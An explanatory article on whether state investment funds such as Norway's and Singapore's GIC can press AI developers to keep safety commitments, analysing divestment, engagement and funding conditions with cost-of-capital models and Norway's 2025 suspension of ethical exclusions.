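# State investment funds and AI safety: capital allocation as a substitute for regulation

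## State investment funds and the argument for using them on AI developers

A state investment fund is a pool of financial assets that a national or regional government owns and invests for a public purpose. Alaska's oil fund and Singapore's reserves are both examples. The best-known type is the sovereign wealth fund, which a government usually starts with a windfall such as oil revenue, or with foreign reserves that it doesn't need soon. Several of these funds now own part of the companies that train the most capable general AI models ("AI developers"), which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The developers have made public promises about safety, but outsiders have few ways to hold them to those promises. Some writers on AI governance think public capital could help, because a government could make keeping its shares in a developer, or providing new money, conditional on how the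 developer behaves.

### Kinds of fund, and who gives the orders

What a government fund owns depends on its purpose. A savings fund turns temporary income into lasting wealth. It can wait decades for a return, so it buys a lot of shares. The largest, Norway's oil fund, owns a stake in nearly every big listed company in the world. A stabilisation fund covers budget shortfalls, as Chile's does when copper revenue falls. The finance minister may need the money next month, so most of it has to be in cash and bonds, and the fund has almost no investments whose loss would affect an AI developer.

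Strategic funds buy into industries that the government wants to build up or get access to. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a British fund launched this year with £500 million for domestic AI start-ups. Abu Dhabi's MGX is far more ambitious and, according to the newsletter Aroko, holds equity in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

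Public pension funds invest workers' contributions, and their trustees owe a legal duty to the members, which limits what a government may do with the money. A government can also hold shares directly, through its treasury or a ministry. The British magazine Prospect lists Intel, GlobalFoundries and US Steel among the companies in which the second Trump administration has taken significant holdings.

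A state investment fund has an owner, the government or parliament it belongs to, and an operator, the body that runs it from day to day. A written mandate binds the operator. A parliament that wants to press an AI developer can't instruct a portfolio manager directly; it has to change the mandate, which the operator then applies. This protects the fund from a minister's passing enthusiasms but also makes it slow to act. When a treasury holds shares directly, the minister can act at once, for good or bad reasons.

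Fund operators have reasons to want distance from government. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Paradox* (2026), a scholarly overview, links state ownership to suspicions, some of them justified, of political motives and unfair commercial advantage. Under the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code that sovereign wealth funds drew up in 2008, funds should therefore invest on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other considerations in their investment policy. A fund could pursue AI safety within the code if it disclosed that aim in its policy.

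### New money and old shares

When a fund buys Alphabet shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, not to Alphabet. A company receives money from investors only when it issues new shares or borrows.

Anthropic's stock market listing of 19 November 2026 shows both kinds of transaction. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of them were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Anthropic expected to raise some $79.4 billion from them. Existing shareholders sold the rest for roughly $2 billion. Trading opened at $111.50, and by the end of the following day the price had dropped by a fifth to $88.91. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these trades were between investors and did not change what the company had raised.

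A listing also changes the investor's position. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, the company has to publish accounts, and a holder of ordinary size can sell in an afternoon. An unlisted company chooses its investors and negotiates with them, which gives a large fund a chance to write terms into the deal, though its stake will be slower to sell. The distinction isn't absolute, because listed companies still raise new money and can do so privately. Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately to six technology companies alongside its public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

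By December 2026 most of the large American developers had shares on an exchange. Google (through its parent Alphabet), Meta and Microsoft had traded there for years. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June. The big exception is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The expected date has since moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). A state fund that wants to propose terms to OpenAI therefore still has to negotiate privately.

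### Promises without an enforcer

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about testing, securing, delaying or withholding its models. Statutes govern some of these promises, but most are voluntary, so the developer can rewrite them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, but was left out of the version that took effect on 24 February. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a change can be defended on the grounds that a developer that stops alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke,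 Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes. But whether or not the reasons were good, the decision was up to Anthropic.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. Public shareholders cannot hold him to this because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Trust, which Anthropic created, is the closest thing the company has to an enforcer.

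The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more signatories but the same weakness, which is that it isn't legally binding. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported the same month that Trump called it "morally binding".

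Another reason to doubt that promises of this sort will last on goodwill alone is what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named "amoral drift," in which companies founded with a social mission slowly lose it under market pressure and lax law. The Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence* discusses this drift and uses OpenAI as its example. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, but the staff and Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier, got him reinstated.

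### Four means of pressure and five premises

A government can use a state investment fund to try to supply the missing enforcement in four ways. The fund can sell its shares (divestment) and then adopt a standing ban on holding the company's securities (exclusion). It can keep its shares, set standards for the company, and back them with talks and votes (engagement). It can offer new money if the developer accepts a duty in the contract (a funding condition). Or the government can seek a stake large enough to bring board seats, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to transfer half the equity of certain AI companies to a public fund.

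Whichever it chooses, the argument that this will make a developer keep a safety commitment needs five premises:

1. REACH: the fund holds or offers something that the developer would miss.
2. PRICE: losing it costs the developer more than complying.
3. KNOWLEDGE: the fund can tell whether the developer is keeping the commitment.
4. RESOLVE: the fund will carry out its threat.
5. AIM: the fund's owner wants safety, and goes on wanting it.

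A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *C* be what it costs the developer to keep its commitment, and *L* what the fund's sanction would cost it. *L* counts only losses that the developer can't make good with substitute capital, meaning money from other investors who don't ask for the condition. Let *p* be the chance that the fund notices a breach, and *q* the chance that it then acts. A developer that looks only at money will comply when

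*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

REACH requires *L* to be above zero, and PRICE requires it to be larger than *C*. KNOWLEDGE concerns *p*, and RESOLVE concerns *q*. The scheme can fail if several premises are only moderately satisfied. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $1 billion and that the fund's sanction would cost it $3 billion, so PRICE holds. If the fund has an even chance of noticing a breach and an even chance of acting on it, the expected penalty is $750 million. That is less than the cost of delay, so the developer does better to break its word.

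AIM doesn't appear in the inequality because it determines what the fund asks for. A fund with plenty of leverage might use that leverage to get a data centre built in its own country.

### The case for using the funds

Proponents start from the developers' need for money. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI planned in September to raise $30 billion and later cut the target to no more than $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Companies in this position have to care about their cost of capital, the return investors require to finance them.

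AI developers already raise money from state funds. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds and co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026. OpenAI's history suggests that a large investor can influence a developer. When Microsoft helped bring Altman back, it prevailed over the board responsible for guarding the company's mission. A proponent can reasonably ask why a public investor shouldn't use similar influence to promote safety.

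The funds' weight is easy to overrate, though. GIC invested billions for about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Estimates for all sovereign wealth funds together vary widely depending on what is counted. UAO Research cites roughly $15 billion of direct investment in AI in 2025 and close to $46 billion of venture investment in eight months. Even the larger figure is well below the $81.3 billion of stock that changed hands in Anthropic's public offering. REACH looks much better for several funds acting together than for any one of them.

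The theory behind the case comes from work on market governance, the use of financial incentives to steer how companies behave. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, examine insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, the inspection that an investor carries out before buying. They describe an investor's view of an AI project with a standard formula for risk-adjusted value:

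RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the returns could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A project with an expected return of 100 and a σ(X) of 40 is worth 80 to an investor whose λ is 0.5, and 96 to one whose λ is 0.1. Tomei and colleagues hold that λ is low during a wave of hype, so risky projects attract money on nearly the same terms as safe ones. Due diligence should counteract this, because investors who can see which developer runs the greater risks will charge it more for capital, and a developer that cuts its risks will get cheaper capital.

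In Tomei and colleagues' model, λ depends on *I*, the gap between what the company knows and what investors know: λ(*I*) = λ₀ · e^(*s*·*I*). The gap makes investors too cautious if *s* is positive and reckless if it is negative. Standardised disclosure narrows the gap in either case, which is why they focus so much on what developers should disclose. The model is an illustration, and they don't estimate *s* for real investors.

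In the formula, E(X) covers private returns, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it. A state fund has more reason than a private investor to add it, because the government that owns the fund would have to pay if an AI system disabled a power grid. Tomei and colleagues don't make this argument, but it is probably the best one for public capital in particular. Large pension investors already reason similarly. Railpen, which manages the pensions of Britain's railway workers, calls itself a "universal owner" because it holds a little of everything, so a shock to the whole economy hurts it wherever it invests. Sovereign funds fit this description fairly well. They remain highly diversified across sectors despite the AI boom, according to *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign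 Wealth Funds (IFSWF). But a universal owner also profits from the boom. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a fund that tracks the American market has a financial reason not to slow them down.

Capital also crosses borders more easily than law does. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the most of this point. A parliament legislates for its own territory, while a fund in Oslo can put the same questions to a laboratory in California as to one in Beijing, and no treaty has to come first. "The questions travel with the money," as they put it. They propose a test that a fund could apply without a staff of AI engineers. For each claim to be in control, the developer should supply a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has actually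 used or tested, or else an admission that nobody has. A fund can check whether an answer has those parts. That gets it some way towards KNOWLEDGE, although a complete answer can still come from a company with an unsafe model. (Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

In a bolder version of the argument, the state helps build the AI industry and owns part of it. *Lead, Own, Share* (2025), a paper that Matrice Jacobine posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that savings, stabilisation and strategic funds invest in computing infrastructure, its supply chains and AI developers, much as states have managed natural resources. The stakes could range from a small minority to a majority. On this view, ownership lets a democratic government keep influencing the technology and gives the public a share of the proceeds. The paper describes such funds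 as more flexible and scalable than regulation alone.

The evidence that investor pressure makes companies safer is weaker than the theory. Tomei and colleagues cite BP as an example, whose share value fell by 55%, or $105 billion, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. They credit investors with forcing fuller disclosure and with a turn towards renewable energy worth $5 billion a year. But the investors acted after the disaster, when the losses were already visible, and in 2025 BP sharply cut its low-carbon spending again. The hope for AI is that investors will act before anything has gone wrong, which is much harder. Research is also at an early stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors because the field had paid the question little attention.

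Most proponents don't claim that capital can replace direct regulation, meaning legal duties that bind every company in scope and that a public authority enforces. Tomei and colleagues explicitly don't claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society's interests, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want experience to build up through contracts while legislators write the law. The idea of a substitute is politically appealing because a government may own a large fund when it has no prospect of passing a law.

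The proponents also have much more to say about REACH, PRICE and KNOWLEDGE than about the other two premises. GIC's conduct bears on one of those two, RESOLVE. The head of its technology investment group wrote the day after Anthropic's debut that the fund invests "through the IPO and beyond". He also said that Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development had strengthened GIC's confidence, so safety evidently has some influence on the fund's decisions to buy. But GIC will find it hard to threaten to withdraw after saying publicly that it intends to remain an investor.

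The British fund exists to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Ma (2026) argues in *AI needs its own sovereign fund* that well-designed public funds can avoid a conflict between regulating companies and owning them, and that governments should reinvest the proceeds in national capabilities. These are ordinary government aims, but a fund could achieve all of them without ever objecting when a developer releases a model too soon.

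## Divestment: what selling shares does to a company

Divestment is the easiest of the four means of pressure to use, because a fund can sell its shares without anyone's permission. The difficulty is satisfying PRICE, the premise that the sanction costs the developer more than keeping its promise would.

Trading in existing shares leaves the company's own money untouched, so any effect has to be indirect. The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two ways it could happen. One is that the new owners run the company differently. This tends to work against the seller, because whoever buys the shares is probably less bothered by the thing that made the fund sell. The other is through the cost of capital:

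1. The fund sells, and other investors have to end up with its shares.
2. They already hold as much of the company as they want at today's price. More would expose them further to its bad luck, so they buy only if the price drops.
3. A lower price for the same expected profits means a higher expected return, so the company's cost of capital has gone up.
4. The company gets less for each new share it issues. It drops projects that no longer pay, or it reforms to win the excluded investors back.

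A project that costs $100 million and brings in $110 million a year later is worth doing when capital costs 9%, but not when it costs 11%. The logic holds at every step, but the size of the effect depends on how far the share price has to drop in step 2.

### How many investors have to leave

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built the first formal model of this process. In the model, investors dislike risk, and green investors refuse to hold polluters' shares. Fewer investors then bear the polluters' risk, and they want a higher return for it, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter pays to clean up if the reform costs less than it would save on capital.

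With realistic numbers in the model, green investors had to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter would reform, and at the time they controlled at most 10%. Below the threshold, divestment still raises the cost of capital slightly, but no company changes its conduct. The 20% figure depends on how much it costs a polluter to clean up, so it can't be used as a threshold for AI. A state investment fund acting alone would still fall far short of a share that large.

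Berk and van Binsbergen work out how much dearer capital becomes. They start from the standard textbook model of share prices, which covers a single period and assumes that all investors like a high average return and dislike variance to the same degree. Then they let some investors refuse the targeted shares and compare the two outcomes. Leaving out a small correction, their result is:

rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × *w* × *g*/(1 − *g*) × (1 − *ρ*²) × *v*

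MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. The excluded shares make up a fraction *w* of the market, and the investors who exclude them own a fraction *g* of all wealth. *ρ* is the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest, and *v* is the variance of the excluded shares divided by that of the market.

For American shares, Berk and van Binsbergen use a premium of 6%, a *w* of 27%, a *g* of 2%, a *ρ* of 0.93 and a *v* of about 1. With these values, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The effect is small largely because the correlation is high. When two groups of shares rise and fall together, investors will swap one for the other for very little extra return. Even if *g* is 33%, the highest estimate, which comes from the sustainable-investing industry itself, the effect is only 10.6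 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, reach nearly the same number, 0.49 basis points, with a different model in which some investors get satisfaction from owning greener companies. But they warn against concluding that divestment never works. If half of all investors divested, their estimate would rise to 24 basis points.

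Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices. They followed the American companies that entered or left FTSE4Good, an index of companies with good social and environmental records, between 2002 and 2021. They estimated that joining the index raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But the largest fund that follows the index had about $12 billion in 2021, in a market worth $50 trillion. The test therefore shows that small investors have small effects, but not how much effect a giant fund would have.

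### A worked example

Suppose that an investor who owns 1.5% of world equities, roughly the position of Norway's fund, excludes one large listed AI developer. The formula needs three inputs about the developer, and the values here are assumptions. The developer makes up 3% of world equities, its shares are twice as volatile as the market (so *v* is 4), and their correlation with the rest of the market is 0.6. With a risk premium of 6%, the rise is

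0.06 × 0.03 × (0.015/0.985) × (1 − 0.6²) × 4 ≈ 0.00007

or 0.7 basis points. The table repeats the sum for larger groups of excluding investors.

| Share of world equities owned by excluding investors | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Extra return on $100 billion of new shares, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.7 | $7 million |
| 10% | 5 | $51 million |
| 33% | 23 | $227 million |
| 50% | 46 | $461 million |

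In the earlier example, a delay cost the developer $1 billion. No company would accept that cost to save $7 million a year, so by this calculation PRICE fails by a wide margin.

The result looks less hopeless if the developer's managers care about the value of all its shares, not only the ones it is about to sell. If investors want an extra return of 0.7 basis points a year for thirty years, the share price has to drop by roughly thirty times that, or 0.2%. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is a paper loss of about $8 billion. A manager whose own wealth is in the stock would, in principle, rather accept the $1 billion delay. In practice, a share this volatile moves by nearly 2% on an ordinary day, so nobody could detect the 0.2% drop. The formula also assumes that the loss lasts, which it must do to have this effect.

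Selling a company's shares may not change their price at all. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) note in *Exit versus Voice* that when some investors in their model sell their shares in just one company, the other investors buy them, the sellers buy an equal number of shares elsewhere, and no price changes. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives the same result when *ρ* is 1, because investors can then get the same risk exposure from other shares. AI developers are probably not that replaceable in a portfolio, but the more their shares move together, the closer the price effect is to zero when a fund excludes just one of them.

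### Leaving or staying

Broccardo and colleagues mainly ask whether investors who care about harm do better to sell their shares (exit) or to keep them and vote (voice). In their model, each company either does a known amount of harm or pays a fixed cost to avoid it. Some investors are slightly altruistic, meaning they give some weight to other people's welfare.

In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million, but it put the waste into the Ohio River, at a cost to society of about $350 million. An investor with $500,000 spread over the whole American market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had paid for incineration. Even a faint concern for others would be enough to make that investor vote for incineration. The Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million, so to vote the same way it would have needed to give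 others about 1% of the weight it gave itself. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. If most shareholders are like the small investor, a binding vote gives the best result for society.

Exit does worse than voice because it costs the investors who sell money. Selfish investors buy the shares that altruists sell and earn more on them. In the DuPont example, nobody divests unless the most altruistic investors give others at least 4% of the weight they give themselves. Exit can also push companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent. But if most shareholders care only about money, voice achieves nothing, and exit works better, though still poorly.

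Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that shareholders can force a change by majority vote. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold most of the votes and, like the Bronfmans, have a great deal to lose. The second is that everyone agrees on how much harm the company does. The harm from a new AI model is usually disputed, and the developer knows more about it than its shareholders do. Broccardo and colleagues accept that both strategies may be less effective when companies are better informed, and say it isn't obvious which would weaken more.

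*Influence without Activism*, a study of American public pension funds, offers some evidence that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when environmentally minded funds owned more of their shares. It found no effect from changes in other funds' holdings. Funds might simply buy companies that were about to cut emissions anyway. To address this, an earlier version of the study, *Divestment and Engagement* (2024), classified funds by the political party that controlled them and used shifts in control that came from state politics. It also used the trades funds make to rebalance after gains or losses on their other assets.

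The green funds didn't seem to file more shareholder proposals or vote against more directors. Managers may have adjusted to what their owners wanted. If so, a state fund that sells its shares gives up influence it had simply by owning them. This influence is less certain for AI safety, because managers can guess a green fund's views on emissions but may not know a pension fund's views on model testing.

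### When dearer capital makes a company behave worse

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that divestment can do harm if it succeeds in raising a company's cost of capital. They find that heavy emitters ("brown" firms) pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while the emissions of companies that were already clean hardly change.

This happens because a higher cost of capital makes later money worth less. A cement maker, for example, can keep using its dirty kilns, which bring in money now, or pay for cleaner ones that bring in money later. A higher cost of capital favors keeping the dirty kilns. Hartzmark and Shue divide companies into fifths by emissions relative to output. The average company in the dirtiest fifth emits 261 times as much as the average one in the cleanest, so its choices matter much more.

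A change in the cost of capital is hard to separate from everything else that happens to a company, so researchers use several methods. They look at the returns of the rest of the industry, which one firm's emissions can't have caused. They estimate the cost of capital implied by share prices. They also compare heavily indebted firms with others when the whole industry has a good or bad year. According to Evidence Investor, when the cost of capital estimated from share prices goes up by one percentage point, a brown firm tends to emit 6.2 tonnes more for every $1 million of sales.

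Few of these changes in financing came from divestment. Hartzmark and Shue assume that companies respond to more expensive capital the same way, whatever the cause. They don't claim that sustainable investing does harm overall, because a company might still reform to get cheaper capital later. But they find that investors have mostly failed to offer heavy emitters cheaper capital for reforming.

The timing argument applies to AI in one respect, because a higher cost of capital can lead a developer to release a model sooner. Suppose a developer can release a model now and earn $10 billion one year from now, or test it for another year and earn $11.5 billion two years from now, because customers trust it more. When capital costs 10%, the two plans are worth $9.1 billion and $9.5 billion today, so the developer waits. At 16% they are worth $8.6 billion and $8.5 billion, so it releases the model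 without the extra testing. Long contracts for computing add to the pressure to release early. A developer that has to pay for data centres whether or not it raises money is in much the same position as an indebted cement maker, and it can cut testing more easily than it can get out of a lease.

In cement, the dirty project is the old, cheap one, but an AI developer's riskiest project may well be its next, larger model, which needs huge sums up front and pays back late. A higher cost of capital would probably lead the company to train smaller models and also to test them less. Whether this is safer depends on whether the smaller models reduce risk more than the reduced testing increases it. Hartzmark and Shue's data cover greenhouse gases, so they don't show which effect is larger.

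For a single fund, the danger is mostly theoretical. The developer in the example changes its decision only when its cost of capital passes 15%, and the fund can raise that cost by only 0.7 basis points. The danger becomes serious for a coalition large enough to move the price, and only such a coalition could make PRICE true through the cost of capital.

### Stigma, followers and published reasons

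Divestment has effects that the price models leave out. Broccardo and colleagues take people's preferences as given, although a campaign can change them, and they call this the biggest limitation of their analysis. The press covers a shareholder vote at most twice, when a company announces it and when the votes are counted, but an exit campaign makes news every time a famous institution joins. Broccardo and colleagues also cite research which found that corporate boycotts succeed mostly by hurting a company's reputation in the media, and much less by reducing sales.

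An AI developer's own staff are the people most likely to care about its bad reputation. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a boycott by workers may succeed where one by customers fails, because highly qualified workers are harder to replace. A developer can find another buyer for 1.5% of its shares in an afternoon, but needs much longer to replace a team of senior researchers who would rather not work for an excluded company. A staff boycott is plausible, but a fund can't count on it, and researchers who believe in the company may think the fund is wrong.

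Other investors may also follow. In the model, the more investors divest, the less altruism each needs to find divesting worthwhile, so one large investor such as Norway's fund can sometimes lead the rest to divest. The fund publishes its holdings, which helps because anyone can check that it has sold. *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) offers some evidence that others do follow, finding that endowments and pension funds reduced their holdings in companies that Norway had excluded. But many investors would have to follow an exclusion for it to have much effect on an AI developer. The table above shows that even if the group grew to 10% of the market, the developer's cost of capital would rise by only 5 basis points.

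Publishing its reasons for selling is a more promising channel for a fund, because the effect doesn't depend on the fund's size. If a fund discovers that a developer skipped tests it had promised, and says so, other investors learn something about the company's risk of lawsuits and regulation. In the risk formula that Tomei and colleagues use, expected returns fall or the spread of possible returns widens, and either makes the shares worth less to everyone. This reply depends heavily on KNOWLEDGE, though, because the fund has to tell investors something they don't already know, not repeat what newspapers have reported.

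### What happened to companies that Norway excluded

Event studies can test for some of the effects of divestment. The researcher estimates how a share's price would have moved on the day of an announcement, given how the market moved, and treats the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the announcement's effect. Norway's fund is the obvious subject because, until exclusions were suspended in 2025, it named the companies it excluded and gave its reasons.

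Most of the studies find a drop at the announcement but differ on whether it lasts. Atta-Darkua puts the average loss at $65 million of market value, which the companies regained within two weeks. *Can an influential and responsible investor indeed be influential through responsible investments?* (Nguyen, Lindset and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund's ethical announcements can move prices immediately. Al Ayoubi and Enjolras (2021) cover 149 companies that the fund excluded between 2006 and 2018 and find a significant fall, which was permanent for "norm-based" exclusions, those made because a company breached accepted standards of conduct.

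The fund sells before it announces, so a study that begins on the day of the announcement misses the selling. Berle, He and Odegaard (2022) therefore start earlier. In the month before the announcement, while the fund was selling, prices rose by about 1.5%. The announcement cut that gain to about 1%, but prices then recovered and finished about 3% up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sale itself raises a company's cost of capital, and any effect seems to come from the announcement.

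Al Ayoubi and Enjolras's result offers some support for using state funds to influence AI developers, since a broken safety commitment is a matter of conduct. But their result is the exception. Broccardo and colleagues also cite a classic study of the campaign against apartheid, which found that divestment had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. On balance, the evidence suggests that divestment causes only a brief dip in a company's share price, which gives a developer little reason to change its plans.

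The closest precedent for excluding an AI company is Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software that Norway's fund excluded in 2022 over the risk that its products contributed to human rights abuses. Its exclusion shows that a fund can drop a software company for what customers do with the product. A fund would have much less evidence to publish against an AI developer that broke a safety commitment. Journalists and human rights groups can find the victims of surveillance, but skipping a test or weakening security may leave no trace outside the company until something goes wrong. Cognyte was also tiny next to Alphabet or Anthropic, and a fund can exclude a small company without much effect on its own returns.

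### Selling out of an unlisted developer

OpenAI's shares are still not listed on an exchange, so a fund that wants to sell its stake has to find a buyer privately, and unlisted companies often reserve the right to approve the buyer. The sale also sets a price when there are few others to compare it with, and investors may use that price in the next funding round.

This gives a seller more leverage than it has on the stock market. Suppose OpenAI wants to raise $20 billion, and a well-known fund sells its stake at a discount just beforehand. If the new investors then insist on paying 5% less per share, the company must give them stock it had valued at about $21 billion. The existing owners lose about $1 billion, as much as the delay cost in the earlier example. Consistent with this, a research review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divesting from listed shares has little effect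 beyond the very short term, whereas divesting from other kinds of asset can affect valuations and the cost of capital.

To use this leverage, the fund has to sell at a discount and give up whatever access to the company's information came with its stake. It can use the threat only once, and the threat works only if new investors take the discount as bad news about OpenAI. If they attribute it to politics in the fund's home country, they will pay the full price.

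## Whether a fund will carry out its threat: Norway, 2004 to 2026

A threat to sell matters to a developer only if the developer expects the fund to carry it out. The best record for testing this premise, RESOLVE, comes from Norway's Government Pension Fund Global. For two decades the fund excluded companies on ethical grounds, and the reasons were public. It stopped in November 2025, when the finance minister thought the rules might force it to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

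The fund invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad, is worth about $2.3 trillion, and pays for about a quarter of the government's spending. It owns part of more than 7,000 companies, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian business school NHH. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) says that a unanimous parliament gave the fund two ethical aims of equal importance: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to stay out of companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. Selling its shares in a small company to meet the second aim hardly affects the first, so for a long time nobody had to rank them.

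### How the fund excluded companies

Parliament set the ethical criteria in 2004, and a royal decree in November of that year created the Council on Ethics, an independent body that investigates companies in the portfolio. The central bank, Norges Bank, nominates the council's five members, and the finance ministry appoints them. Norges Bank also runs the fund through its investment arm.

By 2025 an exclusion took four steps:

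1. The council picked a company and investigated it, sometimes for years.
2. It compared its findings with the criteria. Some concern products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons. Others concern conduct, and ask whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to such things as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage or gross corruption.
3. If the company met a criterion, the council could recommend exclusion or observation, which meant a place on a public watch list. The central bank's board then decided. It usually followed the council but not always, as Fouche reports in *La Norvège est confrontée à un dilemme concernant la transparence des désinvestissements*.
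4. The fund sold its holding, and the council published its full recommendation with the reasoning.

This arrangement helped the fund carry out its threats. The council was not responsible for the fund's returns, so it had no financial reason to be lenient with a company. The board was responsible for returns, but to keep a company in the fund against the council's advice, it had to overrule the people who had investigated that company.

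The criteria fit AI safety only loosely. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), which keep the earlier criteria, don't mention AI or broken promises. A developer whose model helped a government to persecute people could fall under the human rights criterion. One that only skipped a promised test would have to fall under the last criterion, "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms", which the council would struggle to argue. The wording about risk is more useful, because it lets the council act before anyone is harmed. But an owner that wanted to threaten AI developers over safety would be better off writing a new criterion first.

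### From Caterpillar to the pause

In July 2025 Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, published a report on companies that do business with Israel. She wrote that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet gave almost the whole Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technologies. The war in Gaza had by then made the fund's Israeli investments a political issue in Norway. On 5 August the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked Norges Bank to review them within about two weeks, according to European Pensions' *Norway urges GPFG to review Israeli investments* (2025).

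The fund sold about half of its Israeli holdings. It also sold its shares in five Israeli banks and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used in Gaza and the West Bank. The US government said it was "very troubled", according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд* reports that leading Republicans wanted to restrict visas for the fund's managers and put punitive tariffs on Norway, on top of the existing 15%.

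Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October that the ethical rules needed a review. Twelve days later the 169-seat parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend exclusions, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The minority Labour government won with votes from the right, against most of its usual allies. The resolution barred the council from recommending exclusions and Norges Bank from deciding on them until Norway had a new framework.

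Under the interim rules, the council still investigates companies and passes its findings to the bank. The bank can talk to the company, vote its shares, or sell some of them within its ordinary investment mandate. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* says the council intends to report companies at the same threshold it used for recommending exclusion or observation. The fund therefore still knows as much about its companies as before, but the reports stay private, so other investors no longer learn what the council found.

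The fund made no ethical divestments between the pause and mid-October 2026, according to *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, a Reuters report published by MyJoyOnline. It did sell some technology shares for ordinary reasons. In the second half of 2025 it reduced its stake in Microsoft from 1.35% to 1.26% and in Nvidia from 1.32% to 1.26%, according to Orth's *Norwegischer Staatsfonds schmeißt Big-Tech raus*. Such sales do not accuse a company of wrongdoing or put pressure on it to change.

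### What the government feared

The official documents don't name any company. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025), a letter to the council and the bank, quotes the resolution in full. In it, Parliament first asks the government to keep the fund broadly diversified and global. The ministry's press release gives other reasons for a review: Norway's worst security situation since the Second World War, complicated supply chains, and a blurred line between military and civilian technology. IPE, a pensions magazine, quotes Stoltenberg naming AI as one cause of the blurring.

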